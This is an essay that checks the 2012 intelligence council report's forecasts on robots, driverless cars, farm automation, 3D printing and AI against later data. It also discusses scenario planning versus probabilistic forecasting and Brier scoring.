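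The council expected both gains and losses for developing countries. New machines would make Asian manufacturers more competitive, but might also replace manual workers in industries such as electronics and hold down local wages.

The council did not fully reconcile these expectations. If rich countries brought production home, Asian exporters would lose orders, however good their machines were. The council also left out that outsourcing moves a job to another country, where someone poorer usually takes it, while full automation removes the job. Poor countries that hoped to grow by offering cheap factory labor therefore had more to fear from robots than rich countries did.

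The council had worried about the jobs of middle-class professionals in 2004 and unskilled service workers in 2008, but its 2012 passage on automation is about factories. It had asked a harsher question on the public blog it ran while preparing the report, in a discussion titled "Will We See a New Unemployable Underclass?" That phrase does not appear in the report's technology section.

### Interim results

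The horizon year is still four years away, so any verdict is provisional.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, almost four times the council's figure. More than 2 million of them were in China. Chinese factories installed 54 percent of that year's new robots, and American factories installed about 6 percent. In 2024 Chinese robot makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time.

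These numbers support the council's view that automation would strengthen Asian manufacturers, but weaken its suggestion that robots would reduce outsourcing. China, which had received much of the world's outsourced production, bought the robots itself. The German sportswear company Adidas tried using automation to make shoes closer to its customers, opening highly automated factories in Bavaria and near Atlanta. In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

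The warning about wages in developing countries has some support. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang (2022) followed Chinese households over time and found that workers more exposed to robots were less likely to have a job and earned less per hour. Average pay in Chinese manufacturing still more than doubled between 2012 and 2023, so robots seem to have slowed wage growth for some people without stopping it overall. US factories employed slightly more people in 2025 than in 2012, which fits the council's remark about a slow transition better than its fear of redundancies.

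Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened such a service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 a week in October 2025. Both figures are still small compared with Uber's, which was more than 250 million trips a week worldwide in late 2025.

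The council identified the right obstacle. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Waymo's record is much better. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. This evidence supports the council on accidents, at least for one company. The evidence on congestion is much weaker, because taxis that drive around empty between customers add to traffic.

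The council's date for farm automation was nearly right. In January 2022, nine years after the report, John Deere introduced a driverless tractor, though at first it could only till soil rather than do a full range of jobs. Drones spread faster, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that farmers were using about 400,000 of its agricultural drones by the end of 2024.

3D printing has grown quickly from a very small base. The annual *Wohlers Report* puts the industry's revenue at about $2.2 billion in 2012 and $14.7 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is roughly 0.1% of the more than $16 trillion of value that manufacturers worldwide add each year. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure leaves out much of what companies print for their own use, but no reasonable correction would make the share large.

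The council was right about which products would be printed first. Manufacturers print nearly all custom-made hearing aid shells, and General Electric prints fuel nozzles for jet engines. Apple began printing titanium watch cases in 2025, which suggests that the method can also work for some mass-market goods. The micro-factories have mostly not appeared, and poor countries still import the goods that the council hoped they would print.

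### Machine intelligence and the four scenarios

The technology section mentions artificial intelligence by name once, in the passage on data. The council hoped that AI, together with better charts and better management, would get the right information to the right people without overloading them. It considered it highly uncertain "how rapidly—or even whether—" this would happen. Elsewhere in the section, machine intelligence appears mainly as something robots lacked.

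The council came close to identifying a more important development, the rapid progress of neural networks. It listed image recognition, translation and the processing of ordinary language among the things internet companies already did with large data sets, and noted that storage and computing power were becoming almost free. Neural networks improve with more examples and computing power, and over the next decade they advanced fastest at the tasks the council had listed. The council saw the growing amount of unused data as a management problem, but AI companies later used it to train their models.

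Technology also features in each of the report's four scenarios, though not the technologies in its automation section. In "Stalled Engines", where the United States and Europe turn inward, slow technical progress delays the boom in shale gas. In "Fusion", China and the United States share innovations, and the 2020s become a golden age for clean energy and food production. In "Gini Out-of-the-Bottle", named after a common measure of inequality, rebels acquire drones, cyberweapons and biological weapons. In "Nonstate World", communications technology helps cities, companies and charities take over work that governments do badly.

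None of the four scenarios includes factory robots, driverless cars, 3D printers or AI. The omission is strangest in the scenario about inequality, because the council had warned a few pages earlier that automation could make inequality worse. American workers do fairly well in that scenario because cheap energy brings factories back from Asia, but the council doesn't consider whether robots would do the work in those factories.

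### Probabilities or scenarios

In September 2012, three months before the report came out, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticized the series in *Foreign Policy*. They doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. But in a passage reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they asked whether the council could assign "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities to possible futures".

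This forecast is hard to judge because its wording is vague. The council wrote that robots "could eliminate the need for human labor entirely in some manufacturing environments". Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has had a factory where robots build other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the floor. If one such factory is enough, the forecast had come true eleven years before the council made it. But if "some" means a large part of an industry, it may still be false in 2030. Because the council wrote "could", the forecast would not strictly be wrong even then. The table in the same section uses "will" instead, without explaining the difference.

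A scorable version would need a date, a threshold and a probability, such as "There is a 20 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, at least ten of the world's hundred largest electronics factories will have run for 30 days in a row with no workers on the production floor." A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 every time. One score reveals little, but an average over hundreds of forecasts shows whether a forecaster does better than that.

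Giving forecasts as numbers can also reveal overconfidence. The Washington Times (2012) described Tetlock's 20-year study of 284 experts, who made about 28,000 predictions. When they were 80 or 90 percent sure of something, they were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. Tetlock could discover this only because the experts had given him numbers.

American intelligence agencies have since moved some way in this direction. Their 2015 standard for analysts, which the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018) reproduces, assigns a probability range to each of seven levels of likelihood. The scale defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, for instance, and does not include "could".

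The council uses scenarios because it considers predicting the future "an impossible feat". People's decisions will help determine what happens, so officials need to see where events might turn and what they could do about it. The council wrote its scenarios as fiction and included sudden breaks to get readers to think beyond a continuation of current trends. A company can use scenarios to prepare for a shock without knowing how probable it is. The Claremont Review of Books' *alternative worlds*, a review of the 2012 report, recalls the method's best-known success, an oil company's scenarios that had included the kind of price shock that came with the embargo of 1973–74.

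*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, replied directly to Horowitz and Tetlock. It argued that accuracy may be the wrong test because a government that acts on a forecast can change the outcome, so an effective warning turns out to be false. It added that precise numbers could give officials unfounded confidence and lead them into unnecessary policies.

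The first objection is strong for wars but weaker for industrial robots, since few readers of the report could affect how many robots Chinese factories buy. The second is a real risk, but the word "could" is risky too, because one official may read it as 10 percent and another as 60 percent without either noticing that they disagree. The council could keep its stories and also attach probabilities to the early signs of each one, such as the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers in five years. Five-year forecasts are also easier to learn from, because the people who made them may still be in their jobs when the results come in. Horowitz was still arguing for more forecasting of this kind nine years later. *Geopolitical Forecasting* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) described the government's efforts as "underdeveloped".
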